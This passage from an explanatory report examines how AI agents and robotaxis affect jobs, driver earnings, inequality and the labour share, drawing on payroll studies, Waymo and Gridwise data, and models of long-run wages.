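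The payroll study also compared states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use it most, with the smallest drop in the states that use it least. An effect of AI would produce this pattern, but heavy-use states may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

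### Firms that adopt AI

A more direct test would compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but the payroll study couldn't do this because ADP removes its clients' names from the data. Research using American résumés and job adverts, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, did find fewer people entering junior roles. We would expect this if there were fewer tasks for beginners, but comparisons between firms are hard to interpret.

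Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can give a misleading picture of its effect on jobs. A firm with falling sales may buy AI to cut costs, but it would have hired fewer juniors anyway. A firm that expects to buy AI may pause hiring before it does, which makes the effect of AI look smaller. Another firm may cut staff after losing customers to a rival that uses AI, and the comparison would not attribute those losses to AI. Researchers also have trouble finding out which firms use AI, since job adverts and spending may not reveal what staff use.

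In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

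The Danish result is among the strongest evidence against large effects from advisory AI. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous systems, because the surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and covered chatbots that answer questions. An employer still needs a worker who saves an hour a week with a chatbot, and may not notice the time saved.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The figures that get the most attention come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, up 71% from October and the highest for that month since 2022. Companies attributed 28% of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). By Challenger's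 count, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

That is fewer than one in a thousand of the 163.6 million employed Americans. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, and hiring plans rose by 36%. Companies may therefore be citing AI as the reason for cuts they used to explain in other ways.

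Companies choose the reasons they give for job cuts, and nobody checks them. Telling investors that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better than admitting that sales are weak. The count also includes planned cuts that companies may carry out slowly or not at all. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to use automation to reduce its supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Companies blamed AI for more than 16 times as many cuts in November as in October. AI's abilities did not change that much in a month, so a few large announcements must have driven the increase.

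*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director (2026), questioned the trend in October because labour data did not support it. It reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast advise companies that cite AI for job cuts to name the work it changes. This would be a useful test, since a company that can't say which tasks a system now does probably hasn't automated them.

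The count could also be too low. It leaves out vacancies that companies never fill, which account for most of the effect in the payroll study, and some employers may call cuts caused by AI "restructuring". The count therefore can't serve as an upper or lower limit on the number of jobs that AI has removed.

Customer support offers clearer cases because companies can identify which conversations the software handled. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its support chats in its first month, work it said was equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. The assistant acted autonomously, handling refunds and returns itself instead of advising staff. The figure of 700 is chats converted into working time, not a count of dismissals. Klarna bought much of its support from outside contractors, so any job losses would mostly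 appear in other companies' figures.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of customer support. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the AI assistant and still needed fewer people than it would have without the software.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope with them. In August the bank reversed all the cuts, apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. The number of jobs was small, but this is one of the few cases in which outsiders could compare a company's claim about AI with what its staff were seeing.

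## What has happened to drivers where taxis drive themselves?

Robotaxis are the clearest public example of an autonomous decision system. Their software makes every turn and stop without human approval. They drive on the same streets as human taxi drivers and often serve the same customers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. In China, the technology company Baidu runs Apollo Go.

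### How people help the cars

Waymo's cars still need some help from people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driving software sends a question to a remote assistant when it is unsure how to proceed, perhaps because cones block a lane. The assistant replies with advice, and the software decides whether to follow it, which reverses the roles in an advisory system. Assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously.

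The software sometimes follows bad advice from remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about these workers, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. How much control remote staff have also varies by company. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

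In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles. A week has 168 hours, so the staff time per ride was

70 × 168 × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides = 1.8 minutes

This includes the time that assistants spend waiting for a question.

A law could instead require one operator for every three vehicles. The table compares the two arrangements with ordinary taxis for the same 400,000 rides. It assumes that everyone earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, that the rule covers the whole fleet day and night, and that a human driver completes two rides an hour.

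| Arrangement | Staff time per ride | Wages per ride | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote assistance | 1.8 minutes | $0.59 | about 290 |
| One operator for every three vehicles | 25 minutes | $8.40 | 4,200 |
| Human drivers | 30 minutes | $10.00 | 5,000 |

The rule would cancel about five sixths of the saving in wages. It would cost less if it counted only cars on the road. Wages would then be $4.20 a ride if half the fleet were out at any time.

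All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, but California's regulator publishes some data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state from July to September, or about 4 per 100 rides. If those stops took up all 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, each would last about 44 minutes, which is implausible. Assistants probably spend much of their time waiting or answering questions that the count leaves out. If much of that time is spent waiting, Waymo may need fewer assistants per car as it grows, as a large call centre needs fewer spare staff per call than a small one.

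### Growth in 2026

In September 2026 Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier and close to its worldwide total in February. Quartz reported that the company expected to pass one million rides a week across all its cities by the end of the year. At February's staffing rate, that many rides would require about 175 assistants on duty at a time, or about 735 full-time jobs.

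Growth has been uneven. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until late July, and its California rides fell over the summer. In November the state ordered its cars off freeways. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) links the order to incidents in construction zones on Highway 101. The share of its California miles driven without passengers also rose, from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third. Hubbard found that remote help increased with miles driven, not with rides, so empty cars use up some of the staff time that robotaxis are supposed to save.

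Waymo's rivals are also close to offering driverless rides. *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (Gil, 2026) reports that Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro began testing without safety drivers in November and plan to open to customers in early 2027. Their original agreement was for at least 20,000 cars over six years.

### Drivers' earnings in American cities

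The research firm YipitData estimates that Waymo took 15% of spending on ride-hailing in both San Francisco and Los Angeles in June, and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Drivers' income did not necessarily fall by the same share, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or their own car, or stayed at home.

The most detailed figures on earnings come from Gridwise, which makes an app for drivers and sells analysis of the app's data. Gridwise Analytics (2026) compared five cities that have robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country, using data up to the end of 2025. Drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3% over a year in the robotaxi cities and by 2.6% nationwide. The drop was nearly 10% in Los Angeles. Hourly pay before expenses rose by about 2% nationwide but fell in Los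 Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

Later figures are harder to interpret. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the two years to mid-2026 and reports that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter by the end. Uber and Lyft seem to have given up part of their own income there, since the median fee they kept from a trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64 while the median passenger price stayed at $16.95. Their fee rate (the share of the fare they keep) fell by 46% in San Francisco but by only 3% in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that, in Gridwise's data, Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

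One explanation is that competition from robotaxis forces platforms to give drivers more of the fare where they fear losing them. But two cities are too few to test this, and Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Pay per trip was rising in most places. The national average rose by 7.6% in the year to mid-2026, according to Gridwise, so some of San Francisco's gain may have nothing to do with Waymo. In Los Angeles, drivers may have cut their hours because there were fewer trips or because they found other work.

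Higher total earnings can also hide lower hourly pay. In an earlier comparison, Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* found that hourly pay in San Francisco had fallen by 6.9% while monthly earnings had risen by 7.8%. If the same drivers account for both figures, they worked about 16% more hours:

change in hours = 1.078 ÷ 0.931 = 1.16

Drivers also pay for their own fuel, which these figures don't deduct. Buhl (2026), in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*, reports that drivers in the state blame their troubles on low pay and rising petrol prices, both of which would reduce their income even without robotaxis.

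Average earnings can also rise because the worst-paid drivers leave, which may have happened when Uber and similar services entered the taxi market. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *Driving the Gig Economy*, found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, and losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities. If low earners are now leaving ride-hailing in San Francisco, average earnings there would rise even if no remaining driver earned more.

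These departures are hard to detect because few drivers are employees who can be laid off. Uber said it paid $20.8 billion to some 8.8 million drivers in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*. That averages about $2,400 each over three months, so many must drive part-time. A driver who loses fares may drive less without appearing in any count of layoffs.

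Unions report larger harms than the data can confirm. In Atlanta, where customers order Waymo's cars through the Uber app, the drivers' union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since the service began in June 2025. Landymore (2026) notes in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that the union has no systematic data and relies on complaints and screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat. Gridwise found no fall in hourly pay in Atlanta up to the end of 2025. The union made its claims eight months later, so both could be right.

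### Could robotaxis bring drivers more work?

Robotaxis may also attract customers who then take more rides with human drivers. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied a ride-hailing platform in Asia where customers could request either kind of car and got whichever was available, so who rode in a robotaxi was partly a matter of chance. Those who did went on to take 23.2% more rides a week in total. They also took 10.2% more rides on requests that excluded robotaxis and so went to human drivers.

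This is good evidence that demand rose on that platform, but it doesn't show that drivers as a group earned more. Some customers had switched from rival apps, whose drivers would lose those fares. Customers who used several apps also took fewer rides on this platform in areas that its robotaxis didn't serve. The study measured customers' behaviour, and their enthusiasm might fade once robotaxis are no longer new.

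*The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) presents a mathematical model of another way drivers might gain. Drivers choose where to wait, which can leave too many cars in one district and too few in another. A platform that controls some driverless cars can use them to influence where drivers wait and reduce this imbalance. In some settings the platform then hires more drivers at higher effective pay, but in others robotaxis replace drivers and lower their pay.

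Price could matter more than either effect in the long run. Gridwise Analytics cites projections by the financial data company S&P Global that robotaxis need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for human-driven rides. Waymo's paid trips in California averaged 4.25 miles from July to September. At $1 a mile, a human driver making two trips of that length an hour would take in $8.50 before fuel and platform fees. Few people could afford to drive at that price, however much demand grew. S&P Global doesn't expect robotaxis to overtake human-driven services in the United States until about 2041, so this pressure may build slowly.

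### Wuhan

The strongest finding of lost income comes from Wuhan, an early centre for Apollo Go. Yu et al. collected over 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income and estimated that robotaxis reduced it by 10.9% in the short run. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group's income with the change in a comparison group's over the same period. Drivers they surveyed also said that robotaxis had lengthened their working hours and increased their stress. If hours rose by 5%, for example, a 10.9% fall in daily income would mean about 15% less per hour.

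Other changes could account for part of the loss. China had seven million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to The Star's *Robotaxis are picking up pace* (2024). The study's method removes national trends that affect both groups equally, but not the effect of drivers entering the areas with robotaxis at a faster rate. Fortune (2024) described Wuhan's robotaxis as a fraction of a cab fleet with an estimated 24,000 drivers, and a loss of 10.9% looks large for such a small service. One local taxi company said falling income had forced it to idle four of its 159 cars. Its appeal, which NBC New York reported but could not verify, asked for limits on both ride-hailing cars and robotaxis.

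A later interruption in service provides a way to test the estimate. In March 2026, several Apollo Go cars stopped abruptly in the street, and the service was absent from Wuhan for months, according to AInauten's summary of a report in *The Guardian*. If robotaxis had caused most of the loss, taxi drivers' income should have recovered during those months.

### The jobs that remain

People still clean, charge and repair the cars, update the maps and respond to the software's requests for help. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some of the people who clean and service Waymo's cars used to drive for Lyft. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker describes finding human faeces on the back seats. These accounts show that drivers can move into the new jobs, but not how many have done so or whether they earn more.

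There are probably far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. By the earlier estimate, 400,000 rides a week would keep 5,000 drivers in full-time work, compared with about 290 remote assistants. Making up the difference would take about 4,700 other jobs, or 1.6 per car. If each car needed an hour of depot work a day, the 3,000 cars would support only 525 jobs. This comparison overstates the loss if some robotaxi rides are new or replace private car trips. If half were, the rest would still replace 2,500 driving jobs, about three times the number of depot and remote jobs combined.

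Some of the new jobs are outside the cities that lose driving jobs. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions works only in the United States.

The new work also suits different people. Uber drivers choose their own hours, and many fit driving around another job or family care. A depot needs people on fixed shifts, so someone who drove ten hours a week at irregular times may not be able to take a job there, even if it pays more per hour.

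## Do these systems widen economic inequality?

When robotaxis replace human drivers, the drivers lose fares, depot workers earn some wages, passengers may pay less, and the company that owns the cars keeps the rest. AI agents in offices similarly affect clerks, supervisors, customers and shareholders. Most of the evidence on how automation divides income comes from older machines, because economists have had decades to study them.

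### Between workers

Industrial robots replace people instead of advising them, though they mostly repeat programmed movements and so are not fully autonomous decision systems. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 that had very different shares of the industries adopting robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot.

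Car makers used more robots than any other industry, so this estimate depends heavily on places that build cars. Results also differ between countries. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots cost Germany factory jobs but that business services added enough jobs to offset the loss. German factories kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people, much as American firms seem to be doing in office jobs exposed to AI.

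In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how far each group specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Pay for the groups that specialised in these tasks fell behind pay for the others, and this accounts for 50–70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980.

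That figure covers changes in pay between groups of workers, not automation's effect on average pay or the reasons pay diverged within a group. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of displacement, it relies on a measure of automation inferred partly from falls in an industry's labour share. This time they allowed for weaker unions and greater market power and still found a link between automation and relative pay, but they could adjust only for causes they could measure.

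AI may affect different workers than earlier automation did. Robots and office software mostly replaced routine work done by people without degrees, while language models are good at work that graduates do. If AI holds down graduates' pay, the gap between them and other workers could shrink without other workers being any better off.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts several studies in which AI helped less experienced staff most, including the customer support study, with evidence that firms are hiring fewer junior staff. The studies that found this benefit measured the output of people using advisory tools. Sharp and colleagues doubt that less experienced staff would still benefit most if firms moved to agents that carry out whole workflows, and the model of workers and solvers gives a reason for that doubt.

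Pay has changed little so far, both in the ADP payroll records and among Danish chatbot users. The larger losses seem to fall on people who don't get the jobs, and studies that cover only employed people can miss those losses completely. For example, a firm might employ five juniors at $40,000 and five seniors at $80,000. An AI tool makes the juniors more productive, so the firm raises their pay to $45,000 but keeps only three. Seniors at the firm now earn 1.8 times as much as juniors, down from twice as much. But if the two juniors who lost their jobs find no other work, the original five average $27,000, and the seniors earn about three times that.

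### Between workers and owners

People at the top of the income distribution get much of their income from wealth, which studies of pay leave out. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models both pay and income from wealth.

When machines take over tasks, firms need more machines and more savings to pay for them. In the simplest textbook model, savers eventually supply as much as firms want at a fixed return, so automation doesn't permanently raise the return on wealth. Moll and colleagues instead assume that savers supply more only if the return rises. In their model, automation raises the return permanently, and owners of wealth keep some of the gains that would otherwise have gone into wages.

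A higher return also spreads fortunes further apart. In the basic version of the model, a household's wealth (including the value of its future pay) grows steadily until something wipes out its savings, such as an heir who spends everything. Until then,

yearly growth of a fortune = yearly chance of losing it × net capital share

The net capital share is the part of income that goes to owners after they have replaced worn-out equipment. If a fortune has a 4.5% chance of being lost each year and the capital share is 20%, it grows by 0.9% a year while it lasts and is about 2.5 times as large after a century. With a capital share of 30%, it is almost four times as large. Only about one fortune in ninety lasts a century, but those few are the largest.

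Moll and colleagues then used a fuller version to estimate the effect of automating routine jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2014. They measured inequality at the top with a number, here called η, that is linked to income shares by

share of income going to the top fraction q = q^(1 − η)

In the simulation, η rises from 0.54 to 0.65. By this formula, the share of the top 0.1% rises from about 4% to 9%. The actual share rose from 4% in 1980 to a peak of 12% in 2007. Average wages hardly change in the simulation, but real wages fall for most workers below the 80th percentile, and by 10% at the 25th. Productivity rises by only about 2%, so there is little extra output to compensate the workers whose wages fall.

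These results depend on the assumption by Moll and colleagues that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share over the period. They point out that higher markups (the margin between a firm's prices and its costs) or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on wealth at the top. Their estimate that investors' returns have risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s is therefore consistent with automation but doesn't show that automation was the cause. The mechanism should still apply to AI agents, which run on expensive equipment that somebody has to finance.

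Workers who owned enough shares could make up for lost pay with investment gains, but few workers in the United States own that many. The economist Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, notes that AI is pushing up share prices while the bottom half of Americans own practically no shares.

### The American labour share in 2026

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is all the income the economy generates, including government pay and the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers only nonfarm businesses and puts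 the labour share at 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

A falling share does not have to mean falling pay. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year, and FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page of the Federal Reserve's public database, shows a 1.6% fall in the labour share. The wage formula then gives

1.021 × 0.984 = 1.005

Hourly pay rose 0.5% after adjusting for the prices of what businesses produce, and 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, which rose more slowly. Workers' gains were only about half as large as the increase in their output.

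Economic theory gives a good reason to expect AI agents to lower the labour share, as Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, explains in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, which measures how strongly firms switch to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy's income and the owners of machines receive 40%, and the cost of machines then halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as many machines per worker and the split stays the same. If it is 2, they use four times as many, so spending on machines doubles relative to wages and the labour share falls to 43%. Prakken argues that agents can replace some workers almost perfectly, which raises the elasticity just as agents are getting cheaper.

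Prakken does not find the effect in the data, though. The Bureau counts tariffs and other indirect taxes as part of output, but neither workers nor owners receive them, so the surge in American tariff revenue lowers labour's measured share. When he removed these taxes, the labour share had not fallen between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, after falling by about eight percentage points between 2000 and 2022.

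The long decline also makes it hard to blame AI for the record low. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by economists at the New York Fed, puts the labor share at around 63% for much of the late twentieth century. By June 2026 it was 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. Even if AI had caused that entire drop, it would account for only about a sixth of the fall from 63%. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so the 2026 figures are only slightly below that range.

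The New York Fed economists also found that the recent decline happened within industries, and that growth in industries that employ few people contributed almost nothing. Automation would produce that pattern, but so would greater market power, and the declines around the two previous recessions followed the same pattern. Their industry data end in 2024, too early to capture much use of AI agents.

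Two other explanations concern who counts as a worker or an owner. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share to business owners in fields such as medicine and finance. Tax changes encouraged these owners to take their income as profit instead of salary. That part of the decline isn't evidence of machines replacing anyone, although the people involved are mostly rich. The other explanation is housing. Rental income, including homeowners' notional rent, rose by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68%, according to ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology. Housing affects the 49.6% figure but not the Bureau's, which excludes owner-occupied housing.

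| Measure of the labour share | Latest result | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits as a share of all income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Includes homeowners' notional rent |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, businesses outside farming | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | Counts indirect taxes as output |
| Prakken's version without indirect taxes | No fall from late 2022 to early 2026 | Stops before the two most recent quarters |

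Revisions are another problem. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter. The government later revised its figures, and the record low is now the third quarter's 53.0%, so the second-quarter figure must have gone up. A change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter is therefore very weak evidence about AI's effect. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record profits largely predate the AI boom. AI has probably contributed little to the record low so far, and the evidence is weakest for the period in which agents have improved most.

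### Between firms

To use these systems, firms need data, computing power and people who can check the results, all of which large firms can obtain more easily. A small accounting firm that delegates 24 tasks a week, each needing ten minutes of expert checking, has only four hours of work for an expert and would struggle to recruit one. A firm that delegates 240 such tasks can employ an expert full-time.

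Sharp and colleagues describe two ways in which a dominant firm's lead could grow. The firm can use its own data to build better agents, which attract more customers and so generate more data. It can also afford to run more agents at once. But a start-up can now rent abilities that once required hiring a department, just as small firms could share a vision system that none of them could afford alone.

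How much a firm gains also depends on what its AI supplier charges. In the earlier example, a one-hour task costs $40 in wages. If an agent does the task, the firm still spends $10.67 on ten minutes of checking and the occasional redo, so it gains at any price below $29.33. If running the agent costs the supplier $2, the firm and the supplier have $27.33 to divide. A supplier with no rivals could keep nearly all of it. Competition among several suppliers with equally good agents would push the price towards $2 and leave the saving with the firms that buy the service. If those firms also faced strong competition, they would have to pass the saving on to their customers. A displaced worker would share in the gain only as a customer or shareholder.

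Competition seems to be lowering prices, since Prakken describes the cost per token (the unit of text by which suppliers charge) as falling rapidly. But training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, and a customer that has built its systems around one supplier may find switching expensive. Lower token prices also don't guarantee lower bills, because agents use many more tokens than chatbots.

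Daco expects large firms to capture most of the gains at first, as they did with the railways and the internet. In the 1990s, cheaper software then spread through the rest of the economy, and wages rose. AI may follow the same path, but it needs far more capital than software did. By Daco's figures, profits were a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, but that total does not show how much came from AI or which firms earned it.

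### Between users

People also use agents outside work to shop, apply for a school place or dispute a bill. Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access to agents into three parts. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and access to useful tools. Quantity is how many agents someone can run, and a thousand agents can do things that one good agent can't. These advantages multiply, and a skilled user gets more out of the same agent than an unskilled one.

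These systems could widen inequality in, for example, a dispute between a landlord and a tenant over a deposit. If the landlord's agent can search every past ruling and handle two hundred disputes at once, contesting each claim takes almost no time or money. A tenant without an agent has to decide whether the deposit is worth several evenings of paperwork, and many would give up. If the tenant also has an agent, the paperwork is no longer an obstacle, but the landlord's agent may still argue better. Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which a stronger agent consistently got better deals out of a weaker one.

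The opposing argument is that cheap agents could reduce inequality. Rich people already have lawyers, accountants and assistants, so a cheap agent adds more for people who have none. Extra intelligence may also make little difference on many tasks, so most people could get most of the benefit from a "good enough" agent even if the best ones remain expensive.

Whether cheap agents reduce inequality probably depends on the kind of task. An agent that fills in a benefits form correctly is equally useful to its user whatever agents other people have. In a negotiation or a contest for a limited number of places, the outcome depends on how good each side's agent is relative to the others, and a good-enough agent may lose every time to an excellent one. Cheap agents could therefore narrow gaps in access to public services while gaps in bargaining widen.

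Public bodies can also affect whether agents widen or narrow inequality. If an office redesigns its procedures for applicants who use agents, people without one could end up worse off than before. Sharp and colleagues present these as arguments and possibilities, and call for measuring who uses agents and what difference it makes. The Anthropic study of coding sessions offers a small hint, since the main gap it found was between novices and everyone else.

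### Between countries

In the task model, people who lose work to a machine live in the same economy that gains from cheaper output. When service work has been outsourced abroad, the displacement effect occurs in one country and most of the productivity effect in another. Suppose an American retailer pays a contractor in Manila $3 to answer a customer's question and then switches to an AI agent that costs $0.50. The Philippines loses $3 of income, while the retailer saves $2.50 and the AI company, which is probably American too, receives $0.50. If the retailer cuts its prices and hires more staff, most of the new jobs will be in the United States.

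Low wages give the contractor some protection. If checking and correcting the agent's work raises its cost to $2.80 a case, switching is hardly worthwhile, although the same agent would be much cheaper than an American employee at $15 a case. But outsourced work often follows scripts, because the client had to write instructions before sending the work abroad. An agent needs the same instructions, so some outsourced jobs may be easier to automate than the jobs that stayed behind.

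New supervision work can also move abroad, as Waymo's has. Its remote assistants in the Philippines fill about 150 full-time jobs, a gain for the country but a small one compared with the support work at risk.

Profits go to the countries where the owners live. Foreigners can buy shares in American AI companies, but a displaced support worker in Manila is unlikely to own many. Some money also leaves the United States to pay for hardware. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The countries that make chips and servers earn that income whether or not the agents are profitable.

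Poorer countries may also get weaker systems. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and manufacturers have made less powerful versions for some markets. Sharp and colleagues suggest that companies might likewise sell agents abroad that plan less well or can take fewer actions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce this risk, but running them well takes computers and engineers, which are scarce in many poorer countries.

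People in poorer countries have taken up chatbots quickly, partly because they can use them in ordinary language. In August 2025, ChatGPT's website was the fourth most visited in India, and it received 36 million visits from Nigeria. Nigeria has more than 220 million people, so that is only roughly one visit for every six people that month. Agents that can do paid work are harder to adopt than chatbots because they need reliable internet access, online payments and business records that software can read.

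## Could wages fall permanently?

American workers' share of income has been falling while their pay has kept rising slowly. Several economists have modelled how pay itself could fall and stay low. Most of them consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Their conclusions differ mainly because they disagree about how fast machines will take over work and whether there will always be some work that machines can't do.

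### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Arithmetic needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. The economy needs some of every task and can only partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

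Automation raises wages at first, because tasks that only people can do hold back the rest of production, and people can concentrate on them. This stops at a threshold. If one machine can do the work of one person in any task it has mastered, people keep their advantage only while

machines per person > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share they cannot do

With ten machines per person, people stop earning more than machines once machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or about 91%. The remaining 9% don't provide enough work for everyone, so some people have to do the same work as machines, and competition lowers everyone's pay to what a machine earns. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to a case in which tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. In the table, a wage of 1 is what people earned before any automation.

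| Tasks machines can do | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Between the third row and the last, output grows by half while the wage falls by 85%. Wages rise during the first 80%, so the earlier trend would not have predicted this fall.

The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, and that makes human work scarce again. The long-run effect on wages depends on whether automation or machine building is faster. In Korinek and Suh's main example, the stock of machines eventually grows by 18% a year, and wages depend on what share of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year.

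| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 18% | none |
| More than 18% | wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there |

Faster automation helps workers until 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and beyond that rate, going faster hurts them. At 12%, wages still grow, and the labour share eventually approaches 100%, because machines become so plentiful that almost all income goes to human work, which is scarce. These results assume that machines can multiply by 18% a year, but no large economy has ever grown that fast for long. If machines could multiply by only 4% a year, automating more than 4% of the remaining tasks each year would make wages collapse.

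Wages could fall permanently if machines eventually do every human task, and no amount of saving would prevent it. This would happen if the brain's computing capacity limits how complex human work can be. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. In the five-year case, the collapse comes after about three years. With their starting values, the wage ends up about 64% below its initial level, while output keeps growing by 18% a year.

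In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines. The collapse is temporary, but it lasts for a large part of a person's working life.

Wages do worse if production needs land or minerals in fixed supply. If these account for a tenth of output, pay peaks after about ten years and then falls to the machine level, even when machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages do better if AI also speeds up research, which makes machines more productive and so raises pay even for people who earn no more than a machine. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but don't model them together. In their model with workers of differing skill, a shrinking group of top workers can earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the machine level.

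### What would a replacement cost?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about pay and more extreme about the labour share. He divides work into bottleneck work, which growth can't do without, and supplementary work, which it can. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Pay then settles at the cost of the computing that could do the same job:

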